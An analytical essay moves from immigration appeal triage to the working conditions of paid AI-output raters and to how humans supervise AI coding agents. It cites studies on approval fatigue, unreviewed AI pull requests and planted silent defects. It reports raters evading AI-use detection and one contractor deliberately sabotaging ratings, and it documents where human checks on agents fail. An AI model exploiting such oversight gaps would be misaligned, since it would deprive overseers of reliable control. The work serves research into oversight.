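The office had a workload problem. Pending appeals rose from 37,285 in fiscal year 2015 to 202,946 at the end of fiscal year 2025. The new default would have applied only to new appeals, leaving members more time for the ones already waiting.

Other facts suggest workload wasn't the only reason. In April 2025, with the backlog already enormous, the Attorney General cut the number of authorized board members from 28 to 15. The office also made an argument that would apply even without a backlog. It said the change would help offset an "asymmetry", since migrants, unlike the government, can take a board decision to federal court.

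The office defends the cut by pointing out that a larger board hadn't produced more decisions. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2025, 28 members completed 8,405 cases. In the last quarter, 16 to 19 members, 6 of them temporary, completed 11,473. Output per person therefore at least doubled, which could be because management improved or because members read less.

The office also reports that between October 2023 and mid-September 2025 the board sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about one in 450. The office takes this to mean that the board generally agrees with the decisions being appealed, but inattentive review could also produce a low reversal rate. The figure leaves out cases that the board sent back for other reasons.

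It would be easier to tell whether members were short of time or wanted more deportations if the default had been in use for a while. It formally applied to appeals from both the government and migrants. Members who were only short of time should dismiss equally strong appeals from both sides at about the same rate, and should accept more cases as the backlog shrinks. Members who wanted more deportations would treat the two sides differently, even after the backlog had cleared.

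That comparison isn't available because a federal court set aside much of the rule on March 8, 2026, the day before it was due to take effect. The court did so because the office hadn't let the public comment first. The judge wrote that most people appealing "would almost certainly lose their case before the BIA before it even begins", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *US Judge Blocks Trump Administration's Attempt to Fast-Track Immigration Appeals*. Fourteen former board members had made a similar objection, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026). In June, Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026) advised lawyers that several provisions were still not in effect.

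### The case for unequal attention

A quick decision isn't always a failure. *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource* (Levy, 2013) defends giving some cases more attention than others. Federal appeals judges can't give every case full treatment, so if the aim is to leave as few errors as possible, they should spend their time where errors are likely and hard to spot.

Say a court has 80 routine appeals, 1 in 40 of which involves a mistake, and 20 complicated ones, 1 in 5 of which does. It has time to examine only 20 appeals properly. If it chooses the complicated ones, it can correct four mistakes. If it treats all appeals equally and chooses 20 at random, it will find about one.

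Levy thinks some appeals can safely get less attention. Some raise a question judges have seen hundreds of times, such as whether an asylum applicant was believable. Others are obviously absurd, like the claim that a conviction is void because the indictment spelled the defendant's name in capital letters. Still others have already been through a meaningful review. A Social Security case, for example, has usually gone through an administrative judge, an appeals council and a trial court before it reaches the appeals judges. Levy finds that the courts' practices largely follow this logic.

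Formal rules can help with this sorting. A board that receives an appeal with no stated reasons has little to review, and a deadline lets everyone else know when a case is over. But a formal fault is useful only if it tends to go with a weak case, and it may just show that the person had no lawyer. Only 33 percent of people in removal proceedings had a lawyer in 2024, according to the District of Columbia court's opinion.

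Levy admits that appeals by people without lawyers are the one large group that doesn't fit the defense. Courts give most of these appeals little attention because judges expect them to be frivolous, but they raise questions from every area of law, and most haven't had an earlier review. They make up about half of all federal appeals. McAlister (2023), in *Bottom-Rung Appeals*, studied more than 11,000 appeals decisions and found that decisions for people without lawyers were about half as long as those for people with lawyers, even when the outcome, publication status and use of oral argument were the same. Length is a poor measure of care because weak arguments can need shorter answers, but we would expect this gap if judges give the least explanation to the people who are least able to challenge their decisions.

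Another weakness of the argument about earlier review is that each reviewer may be relying on an earlier one who didn't examine the case. Levy notes that some judges already consider the immigration board's review perfunctory, and defends quick treatment of its cases mainly on the grounds that they repeat the same questions. If the board dismissed by default, the federal court would often be the first to review the immigration judge's decision.

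### Telling triage from avoidance

Levy proposes a test that other organizations could copy. The court would give full treatment to a random sample of the cases that normally get little attention, then compare its reversal rate in that sample with the rate in cases it already treats fully. A lower rate in the sample would mean that the sorting works, while an equal or higher rate would mean that judges are neglecting cases that need them. The test is much better than assuming that the sorting works, but it isn't blind, because judges would recognize an ordinary asylum appeal on the argument calendar and might treat it differently.

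The immigration board could do the same. Its record implies that about one in 400 randomly chosen appeals should succeed on the merits. If members read 400 in full and sustained 20, that would be strong evidence that the low rate came from how they usually review appeals.

Low reversal rates aren't quite enough to show that a court's triage is sensible, because the court could sort its cases well and still waste the time it saved. Under sensible triage, judges spend that time on the difficult cases, and the same kinds of case get quick review in busy months as in quiet ones. When harder cases start getting quick review just before a deadline, or the mix changes because somebody redesigned a form, the reviewers are probably saving themselves work.

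### Format slips and faulty reasoning

The same reasoning leads to a prediction about people who rate AI outputs, but this prediction is inferred from research on patents and courts, since none of the studies above observed raters.

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of a tax rule in under 200 words, and the model's answer runs to 220 words and uses a threshold from the wrong year. A rater can write "over the word limit" in a few seconds, and no one checking the work can dispute it. To fault the threshold, the rater has to look up the law and explain the mistake, and a checker who doesn't know tax may mark the rater down. A hurried rater would therefore tend to reject the answer for its length and miss the wrong threshold, which could cost someone money. The same rater would probably have approved a 190-word answer with the same tax error.

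The rating form also affects which mistakes raters make under pressure. They are likely to pass too many outputs if they must give written reasons only for low scores, and to fail more outputs over trivial slips if they must give reasons only for high scores. When raters compare two answers, they are likely to choose the one with fewer visible slips too often.

A company could easily test this directly by giving two groups of raters the same answers at the same pay, and choosing at random which group must explain its passes and which must explain its failures. Some answers would contain only a format slip and others only an error in reasoning. If verdicts on the same answers changed depending on which verdict raters had to explain, the rule would apply to raters as well.

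## What incentives do paid raters of AI outputs face, and how do they respond?

AI developers mostly buy ratings from suppliers such as GlobalLogic, Telus, Outlier and Mercor, and rarely employ raters directly. The suppliers take people on for a project and can drop them when it ends. Outsiders know about this work mainly from leaked documents and from the raters themselves, who may be more likely to speak up when they are unhappy.

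Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes one rating job using OpenAI's internal documents. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. OpenAI asks for answers that are accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A rater can judge warmth just by reading, but often has to look things up to judge accuracy.

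### Pay and waiting

The most detailed figures come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers between April and July 2025, with 15 longer interviews. AWU-CWA, a union that represents some of these workers, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent got paid for waiting. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones would average about $11.75 an hour. Workers outside the United States also put in unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent about 34 percent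 of their platform time on unpaid activity.

Specialists earn more, with some lawyers paid $400 an hour, but rates can also fall quickly. GlobalLogic paid its first "super raters", who included writers and teachers, $28 to $32 an hour for work on Google's products. It later hired others through contractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google’s AI moderators fired for demanding better pay, trying to unionise*. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid $21 an hour and offered the workers similar roles at $16.

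Some raters see benefits in the arrangement. One man who checks AI-generated videos for errors said in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* that the job gives him enough financial stability to keep freelancing as a journalist. Many of the union's respondents liked working from home at hours they chose, especially those with disabilities or small children. Some of them may have few other jobs they can do, which makes the threat of losing this one more serious.

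### Fifteen minutes instead of thirty

In the Guardian report that Casilli reproduces, one of Google's raters said she had 30 minutes for each task when she started and 15 after about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

Suppose a task has two such answers and a rater reads 250 words a minute. Reading both once takes four minutes, which leaves 26 minutes for checking under the old timer and 11 under the new one. Halving the timer therefore cuts checking time by nearly 60 percent.

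A woman who checks facts for Google through two layers of contractors told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she gets five minutes per task, all day, and feels like "a factory worker for knowledge". Among the 69 percent of respondents whose jobs set an average time for each task, more than half thought that time was often too short to do the task accurately.

Raters may also go unpaid for time beyond the limit. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check that a YouTube video, which could be three hours long, broke no rules. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was still paid for five. At $14 an hour, a typical Telus rate in the survey, taking ten minutes to check carefully would reduce the worker's effective pay to $7 an hour.

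A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule on some projects, where a worker who doesn't submit a task before its time limit, say an hour, is paid nothing for it. Almost any rater who found something suspicious after 58 minutes would submit a verdict right away rather than keep checking and risk losing the whole hour's pay.

Raters also worry about losing their jobs. One said that the man in charge of rating projects for Google had told them, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The supplier apparently hadn't secured the contract yet. A supplier competing on price and speed has a reason to rush its raters, even if the developer would prefer slower, better ratings.

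Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ these raters, and that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If that is accurate, careless ratings would mainly distort Google's estimate of its product's quality, which could still affect which version it releases. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025).

### When the rater doesn't know the subject

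Some raters respond to a short timer by giving up the task rather than rating carelessly. More than 60 percent of the union's respondents said they had skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and a third did so every week. This is probably the best response to a task that is too long or difficult, provided someone better placed picks it up.

Some projects discourage raters from skipping answers outside their expertise. Google used to encourage raters to pass specialized answers to someone with the right expertise. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The union argues that this makes ratings less accurate, though it gives no measurements.

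The concern predates that rule. In 2023, Google had raters of its chatbot, then called Bard, judge some answers from their "current knowledge or quick web search" and told them that a "rigorous fact check" wasn't necessary. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that one of the training examples was about the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

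A rater with no medical training can still tell whether an answer about lisinopril is polite, clear and well organized. If the rater must give one overall score, it will mostly reflect those qualities. If raters flag the parts they didn't understand, a developer can give their scores less weight, but only if it receives the flags along with the scores.

Letting raters skip tasks also has a drawback, because those who realize they don't know the answer to a medical question will skip it, while those who are wrongly confident will rate it. A right to skip therefore works best when the supplier also checks who is qualified for the task. In the union's survey, 46 percent of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

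### Scores that nobody explains

Raters are rated on speed and quality. Only 14 percent of the union's respondents found it completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97 percent accuracy using written guidance that didn't cover the range of answers the job involved. The expert platforms seem to have a similar problem. In an article quoted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of workers, describes each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

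Suppliers have a reason to keep some of this secret, since a rater who knows exactly how the checks work can pass them without doing the job. But secrecy also prevents honest raters from learning. One worker asked the union's interviewers how anyone could improve without knowing why a task had been rejected.

Penalties can also be hard to interpret. Thirty-one percent of respondents said a supplier had suspended them at some point, usually without pay. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over unspecified "community guidelines" and got back in only because a friendly manager intervened. A worker with a PhD said people were "randomly let go" regardless of how well they worked. Casilli reports in *New Report by AFP* that in September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who had been working on Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay.

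By the earlier calculation, the threat of losing their income overnight encourages raters to review carefully only if missing a fault makes that loss more likely. If a supplier drops a tenth of its raters at random, reading more closely doesn't reduce a rater's risk. Raters do know when they have exceeded the timer, so a rater who is frightened and can't tell what counts as quality will probably concentrate on speed.

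### Letting a chatbot do the rating

A rater who is short of time can also ask an AI model for the verdict. Suppliers almost always forbid this because they are selling human judgment. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, the largest of which have more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors knew of people who had lost the job for using AI. One said it happens "all the time" and is about the only thing that gets someone removed at once.

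Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor who had been caught shared what appeared to be the termination letter. The contractor admitted to needing "a little boost" and said the work brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. The state supreme court judges who used spare time to write better opinions apparently got some of that satisfaction from their work.

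Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. OpenAI's suppliers consider AI detection software unreliable and don't let these reviewers use it. The reviewers also aren't allowed to tell raters why they are under suspicion. Withholding the reason makes it harder for cheaters to adapt, but it also leaves raters who write stiffly, or who work fast because the timer is short, with little basis for an appeal.

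The checks are also better suited to catching AI-written comments than AI-made choices, because a click on the left-hand answer looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot chose it. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarizes a New Scientist investigation, which found that many people hired to train leading models break the rules by using chatbots for the work. A forum user, Infrapink, posted what seems to be a passage from the investigation, in which one trainer says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. Another used AI illicitly at Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others.

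The best-known measurement of how many crowd workers use chatbots is from 2023 and concerns writing rather than rating. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes how researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarize medical abstracts and looked for signs of ChatGPT in the results. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used it, according to Bloomberg's *Ghost in the Machine Shouldn’t Be AI* (2023). That is only about 15 to 20 people. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the same group estimated the share at around 30 percent. It fell by about half when they asked workers not to use chatbots and made copying and pasting harder.

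We can't infer the 2026 rate among raters from these figures. Chatbots are far better now and more people use them, which should raise the rate, but suppliers also monitor their workers more closely and fire people for using chatbots.

AI assistance can improve a rating. A current model would probably catch a wrong tax threshold that a rater with five minutes would miss. But the developer believes it has bought an independent human opinion. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will share its mistakes and preferences, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

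### Random choices and agreement rates

A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either pay no attention and choose at random or deliberately choose the worst answer. This contractor wants to sabotage the models but doubts that it makes much difference, because hundreds of others are rating too. One anonymous account can't show how common this is, but a rater who always picks the worse answer harms the developer more than one who picks at random.

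Developers usually look for unreliable raters by checking how often two people choose the same answer from a pair. Random choices would match half the time. Most of the published figures are old. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time when rating outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A second group, whose ratings OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed about 77 percent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons.

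These numbers are surprisingly hard to interpret. Say every rater reads carefully but the choices are close, so that each rater independently has an 84 percent chance of picking the more popular answer. Two of them will then agree

$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

of the time. Now suppose instead that 68 percent of raters are careful and always agree with each other, while the other 32 percent click at random. Two raters will both be careful in $0.68^2 \approx 0.46$ of pairings and agree every time. In the remaining 0.54 at least one is guessing, and they agree half the time. The total is $0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73$.

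So 73 percent agreement could come from a diligent workforce facing close calls or from one in which almost a third of the people aren't reading the outputs. The second is unlikely at OpenAI, which had screened its contractors. A developer can tell the two apart by giving the same rater the same pair again a week later. A careful rater will usually repeat a choice, except in very close cases, while someone clicking at random will repeat it only half the time.

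### What do raters reward when checking is hard?

Random errors at least don't favor any particular kind of answer. A shortcut such as choosing the longer or more confident answer does.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed language models to write more or less assertively, had crowd workers mark errors in the answers, and compared the results with their own careful checks. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and tended to give those answers higher scores for overall quality. This is roughly what we would expect if people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they can't easily check the facts.

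Evidence on length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks the models. Length was associated with winning far more strongly than the formatting features were. Adjusting for style changed the ranks of several models, and some small models dropped.

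The Arena's voters are unpaid and have no timer, so we can't attribute their preference for longer answers to working conditions. Longer answers may also win partly because they contain more useful information, which an adjustment for length would wrongly discount. The study of tone handles this problem better because it compared what crowd workers noticed with a careful check of the same answers. Both studies show that raters have these tendencies, but neither varied how much time people had, so we are inferring that a shorter timer would strengthen them.

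These findings also fit only part of the prediction drawn from patent examiners and courts, that hurried raters would punish formatting slips and miss errors of reasoning. Raters missed errors in confident answers, which matches the second half. A fair test of the whole prediction would give the same answers to raters who have five, fifteen or thirty minutes, at the same hourly pay. The answers would contain both surface errors and errors that take work to find.

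### Does scoring by agreement make raters guess the majority view?

When there is no answer key, a supplier may score raters by how often they agree with colleagues. This catches people who click at random, but it can also penalize raters who check the outputs and therefore disagree with colleagues who didn't.

Suppose the longer of two answers is wrong in 20 percent of comparisons. Careful raters always find the right answer, and hurried raters always choose the longer one. A rater gets a bonus $B$ for agreeing with one randomly chosen colleague, and a share $h$ of the colleagues are careful. When the longer answer is right, careful and hurried raters agree anyway. When it is wrong, a careful rater matches the colleague with probability $h$ and a hurried one with probability $1-h$. Working carefully therefore changes the expected bonus by

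$$0.2\,(2h - 1)\,B$$

If 80 percent of colleagues are careful, the expected gain from checking is $0.12B$, where $B$ is the bonus per comparison. Five minutes of checking costs $1.25 at $15 an hour, so checking pays only if the bonus is above $10. If only 40 percent are careful, the expected gain is negative, and a rater who knows that the longer answer is wrong would earn more by choosing it.

The agreement scores in that second workforce would mislead anyone who used them to find good raters. Raters who always choose the longer answer would agree with a random colleague 92 percent of the time, careful raters 88 percent, and random clickers 50 percent. A supplier that dropped the lowest scorers would remove the random clickers first and the careful raters next.

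No published experiment seems to have tested this model on people who rate AI answers for a living. It assumes that raters know roughly what their colleagues choose. Raters working alone at home may not, but they could learn it from their scores or from online groups where they compare notes.

Reviews by a supervisor can have a similar effect. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. Managers often discouraged appeals because they took too much work, and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. The worker also complained that the projects were subjective but "they like to say it is objective". An expert who loses points whenever a less qualified reviewer disagrees is safest giving the answer that reviewer is likely to expect. Hidden questions with known answers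 avoid this problem if the answer key is right.

### Judges, examiners and raters compared

The table sets these conditions beside those of the two groups whose behavior under pressure researchers have measured best.

| | US federal judge | US patent examiner | Paid rater of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fixed salary that can't fall | Salary that rises with grade | Hourly or per task; median $15 an hour in the union's survey |
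| Job security | Life tenure | Civil service job | Supplier can end access without notice |
| Deadline | Public list of late matters twice a year | Average of 19 hours per application, less at higher grades | Often 5 to 15 minutes per task in raters' accounts; overruns may be unpaid |
| Visibility of errors | Losing side can appeal in public | Lapsed patents and lawsuits, often years later | Internal checks; raters may never learn the reason for a low score |
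| Effort of rejecting | Often written reasons, and a possible appeal | Written reasons, then usually an argument with the applicant | Depends on the rating form |

Patent examiners are a closer match to paid raters than judges are, because their employer decides how much time they get for each item. When the patent office shortened that time, examiners granted more patents, and the extra ones seem to have been weaker. A supplier that halves the time its raters get per item is doing much the same thing. Concluding that their ratings get worse is still an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than an inference from judges.

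Workload affects paid raters differently from judges. When the Israeli courts relieved small-claims judges of some cases, the judges spent more effort on the rest. A rater with fewer tasks waiting still has the same time limit for each one, but earns less and may hurry to claim the next task before someone else does. A short queue can therefore put raters under as much pressure as a long one, and studies of judges' caseloads are relevant to raters mainly for what they show about the time spent on each item.

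Raters have to find the faults in chatbot answers on their own, whereas a judge hears lawyers argue for each side. A federal judge who wants to get a case right can also spend an extra week on it without losing pay, while an equally careful rater may have to do the extra work unpaid.

Unlike a trial court, a developer can have several people judge the same pair of answers and take the majority, which could make the raters' judgments more reliable. If each of three raters has an independent 20 percent chance of choosing the worse answer, the majority will choose it only about 10 percent of the time. But if all three simply pick the longer answer, or ask the same chatbot, the second and third raters don't reduce the error rate.

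## Do people who supervise AI agents read what they approve?

Unlike paid raters, whom a supplier hires to judge outputs, most people who supervise AI agents check the agent's work while doing another job. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a login page. The agent stops several times to ask permission to run a command, and at the end it presents a set of changes. Approving a command takes about a second, while reading the finished changes properly may take twenty minutes. The developer's manager will see whether the login page works this week, but probably not whether anybody read the code. By the effort rule from earlier, the developer has a strong reason to approve the changes unread, unless they expect to have to repair any damage themselves.

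### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

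A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a user who read every one might still approve 99 percent. Rejections more than halved between the two posts, which could mean better agents, less attentive users or a different way of counting. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. People can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the rate for commands, but the gap suggests that users read some of what they are asked to approve.

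Many users set up their agents to act without asking for approval. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules broad enough to let the agent run practically any program, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

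Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so a poor result for humans suited it. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline within sessions may also be due to the timing of the swap. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment, and if the swap came at a set time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest.

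### The company that doubled its output

Overseers make a larger decision when they choose whether to add the agent's finished work to a product. Software teams usually handle this decision with a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company officially measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, so reviewing a colleague's work earned no credit. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

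The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The last two columns of this table are a rough calculation that combines the change in review with the growth in volume.

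| Human review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group apparently commented on more pull requests than before, but the increase was far smaller than the growth in pull requests to review. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of attention over more work.

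Reviewers who approve without commenting may still have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Some of the change was also the company's choice. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 percent, and the company began approving some changes automatically. Reviewers also did not single out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same developer in the same month, controlling for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew slightly more comments.

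Two measures gave no sign that more faults got through. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo a merged change, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

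A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. If twice as many faults got in but people noticed only half the share they did before, the number of reverts would stay the same. The result is moderately reassuring about failures that nobody could overlook, but it provides little evidence about subtle ones.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organizations with AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

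Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. The comparable figure was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

### How developers describe their own checking

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They mostly checked the result afterwards, and many used shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the summary for anything odd. When the work involved something unfamiliar, several simply trusted the agent.

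One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer read the code but was poorly qualified to judge it, like a rater without medical training who reads an answer about drug doses.

Another developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This person works on a larger system and has to answer questions in meetings from colleagues who rely on the code. Other developers let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake matters much less. Paid raters rarely have to explain their choices to anyone who depends on those choices.

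Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They have a point, because an agent asked to fix one line may change others too, and the developer then has to review everything again. But a habit that developers need to keep up with their work can still let faults through, and interviews can't show how many.

### Thirty-six people and a silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people read what they approve by planting faults in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each to complete with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the automated checks because of a fault. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. They told participants in the instructions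 that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of the misses came from doing nothing at all:

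| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More thorough checking might have prevented the first 29 misses. In the other 14, the participant had made a specific effort, so the cause was probably a lack of skill or understanding. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

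Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would catch it.

The 39 percent success rate is also specific to these tasks, ranging from 8 percent on one to 75 percent on another. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and so didn't seem to need much effort. The study didn't vary workload, so it can't show how much a heavy workload would change the way people check an agent's work.

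### Reasonable trust or inattention?

Reading everything would waste much of the time that agents save. Suppose a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage, and even a quick look would catch that command. Looking at each command then prevents an expected loss of 50 cents. A five-second look is worthwhile because it costs about 8 cents, but a one-minute investigation costs $1, which is more than the loss it prevents.

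These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a very reliable agent can justify skimming without justifying blind approval. A developer who would bear only a tenth of the damage would still rather approve without looking, because looking costs them 8 cents and saves them 5.

Some of the evidence is consistent with reasonable trust. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they deliberately checked unimportant work less. One of them was aware of checking less and blamed a lack of discipline.

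Other findings look more like inattention. Participants in the experiment were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught it. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One success shouldn't restore that much trust in an agent that has just failed. The second group had only six people, though, so this is only a hint.

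The most useful missing evidence is a careful second review of a random sample of approved work. If the second reviewers found almost no problems, light checking would be justified for that kind of work. Anthropic has somewhat similar evidence. In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions it examined, a grading model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But a safety system had already flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data, so the figure doesn't give the rate in ordinary use.

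A low fault rate still wouldn't show that reviewers knew when to pay attention. A company could check this by comparing how long they spend on harmless commands with how long they spend on commands they can't undo. If their trust is reasonable, they should spend longer on the commands they can't undo.

Breaks would provide another test. Fifty harmless commands in a row are evidence that an agent is reliable, so some decline in checking over a session may be sensible. A ten-minute break doesn't change that evidence, but it lets people rest. If reviewers catch more planted dangerous commands after the break, fatigue caused part of the decline.

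### Falling review times as a warning sign

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. Inattentive reviewers approve more, but only slightly more when the agent makes few mistakes. If 3 changes in 100 are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 97 and someone who reads nothing approves 100. Over a month of 100 reviews, that difference could easily be due to chance. A drop in average review time from six minutes to 20 seconds would be much easier to see.

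Faster review can have innocent causes, such as smaller changes, better automated tests or a reviewer who has learned the code. The second sign that Mitchell and colleagues propose is review time that doesn't rise with the complexity of the agent's work, and it helps rule out some of these causes. An experienced reviewer may read all changes faster than before but should still need longer for 400 lines than for 10, so a reviewer who approves both in 20 seconds hasn't read the longer one.

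However, a company has to measure the time people spend reading. He and colleagues used records of when someone first reviewed a pull request and when it was merged, and most of that interval could be waiting. The interval was about 20 percent longer for AI-authored pull requests after the mandate, but that doesn't mean anyone spent longer reading them.

Measuring keyboard and mouse activity isn't much better. In the 36-person study, keystroke rates and cursor movements didn't distinguish tasks where participants caught a defect from tasks where they missed one. Participants who caught a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also tended to rate their checking as more thorough when they caught a defect than when they missed one. It therefore seems better to compare reviewers with their own past behavior than with each other.

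Reviewers who know their employer is timing them can leave a change open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that employers could use the data for surveillance or performance reviews. A sudden fall in review time is probably best treated as a reason to investigate, for example by planting an error and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

### When do approvals become training data?

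An approval affects later models only if a developer trains on it or on the approved work, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that happens. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success, training could favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They don't show that any company has trained an agent this way.

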